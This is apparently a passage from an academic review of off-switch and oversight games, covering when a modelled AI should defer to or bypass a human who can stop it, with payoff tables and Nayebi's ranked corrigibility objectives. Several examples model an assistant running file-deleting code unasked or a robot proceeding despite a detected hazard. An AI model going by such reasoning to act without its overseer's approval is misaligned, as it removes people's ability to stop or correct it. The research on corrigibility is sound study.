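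Benavoli and colleagues also show how training can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to pick the better of two answers from a language model, even when those people find the answers impossible to compare. People may then pick differently on different days, and the robot will treat the inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people decline to choose, which means giving up the completeness axiom.

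### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may be right to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a human's computer. Only she knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

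| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human learns nothing about the code. She should stop it on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The assistant does better to run legacy code at once and defer only when the code is modern. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant defers, so she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75. If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, it could always defer, and the expected payoff would be 2.

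Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other side knows, the better-informed side can make every decision. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always defer if the human can see only the first digit, but should run one type of code without asking if she can see the whole number. Letting the assistant send her one more kind of message can also change how often it should defer from always to almost never.

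These results assume that the human and the AI have the same payoffs, that asking the human doesn't lower those payoffs, that the game has one round, and that the two coordinate on the best joint plan. Under those assumptions, bypassing her is good for her by definition. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about, so the best plan in the model could still be bad for her.

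Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers what happens when the AI and the human don't coordinate. A warehouse robot is about to lift an item from a high shelf, and only the robot can detect that a bracket will give way. The lift is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the lift to be worth 49 and would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead despite detecting the hazard. If she understood a request as a warning, she would stop the lift. Tong shows that she can learn this over repeated rounds by watching the outcomes or noticing when the robot asks.

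The failure also depends on the robot having only two choices, to go ahead or to ask. In the original game it could also switch itself off, which here would avoid the loss of 840 without the operator's help. The example is therefore most relevant to systems that can't cancel their own proposals.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study agents that learn over many rounds when to ask, and overseers that learn when to check. They prove that if acting alone more often benefits the agent, it can't harm the human. The proof requires that asking carry a penalty and that a single function track how each side's payoff changes when that side changes its behaviour. They treat these conditions as specifications for designers to meet. When they trained two language models, one in each role, safety violations fell on tasks that involved software tools.

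### Ranking deference above usefulness

Another way to keep deference from fading is to make it a goal in its own right, so that it doesn't depend on what the agent still has to learn. Harms would train an agent to have corrigibility as its only goal. Benavoli and colleagues would rank obeying shutdown instructions above every other task, so that no amount of success at other tasks could make up for ignoring a shutdown instruction.

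Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five objectives in order of priority.

1. Deference: the agent scores 1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting or switching itself off without it.
2. Access to the switch: it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
3. Truthfulness: it scores 1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
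4. Low impact: it loses up to 1 point for changing how well it could achieve various other goals, a version of attainable utility preservation.
5. Usefulness: it scores points for the task itself, up to a fixed limit.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights far enough apart to preserve their order of priority. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. The agent gains 2 × 43 = 86 by waiting instead of acting. It loses at most 44 in truthfulness, 21 in impact and 20 in usefulness, for a total of 85. It therefore waits, however confident it is that the action is good and whatever it knows that the human doesn't.

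Nayebi proves that such an agent always defers in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. But an agent that always defers can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The human must be vigilant, meaning she stops the agent whenever shutdown looks better given what she knows. Immediate shutdown must also have a value of at least zero on average, which may not hold for an agent flying a plane.

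Nayebi also allows for agents that learn their objectives imperfectly. The limit on the probability of failure rises in proportion to the agent's errors and falls as the safety margins grow. In the example above, the margin for deference is only 1 point. Designers can widen it by raising the weight on deference, but this also magnifies any mistake the agent has made in learning what counts as deferring. The proof requires a limit on the worst such mistake in any situation, which would be hard to establish for a neural network. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. He also proves that no general method can determine whether a hacked agent will ever stop being corrigible.

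Nayebi's agent always defers, so with the 99% chance of success and the 10% error rate from before, it would wait and give up 0.92 each time. Its designers would be accepting a small, regular loss to protect against an agent that is confidently wrong.

### What independence contributes

The robot in the off-switch game maximises expected utility, and its decision follows from the independence axiom. Suppose the human never errs. Acting and deferring both have a 60% chance of giving her a payoff of 10. In the other 40% of cases, acting gives −8, while deferring gives 0 because she switches the robot off. Independence lets us ignore the shared 60%, so deferring is better because 0 is better than −8. A robot can therefore value the human's power to stop it without violating the axiom.

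Nayebi's agent also obeys the independence axiom. Nayebi calls the ranking of objectives lexicographic, meaning that a higher priority always outweighs a lower one, but the weighted sum is an ordinary utility function over outcomes that include whether the agent waited for permission. The absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues give to shutdown instructions conflicts with the continuity axiom. If disobeying is infinitely worse than failing at a task, no chance of success, however high, can make up for even a tiny risk of disobeying. Such a ranking can still satisfy independence.

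None of these studies considers a robot that violates independence. Wängberg and colleagues mention Allais, but only because inconsistent preferences might lead the human to make mistakes. If the robot followed Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², acting at 60% confidence would be worth −8 + 0.36 × 18 = −1.52, so a robot that had to decide alone would switch itself off, which is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never errs would be worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6. Leaving the off switch to her is therefore worth 3.6 more to this robot than deciding alone, compared with 3.2 more for an expected-utility maximiser.

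If the human errs more than about 30% of the time, the cautious robot also stops deferring, but it switches itself off instead of acting. It loses this safer response as it grows more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.64, and the robot will bypass a human who errs more than about 0.8% of the time. The limit for an expected-utility maximiser is almost exactly the same.
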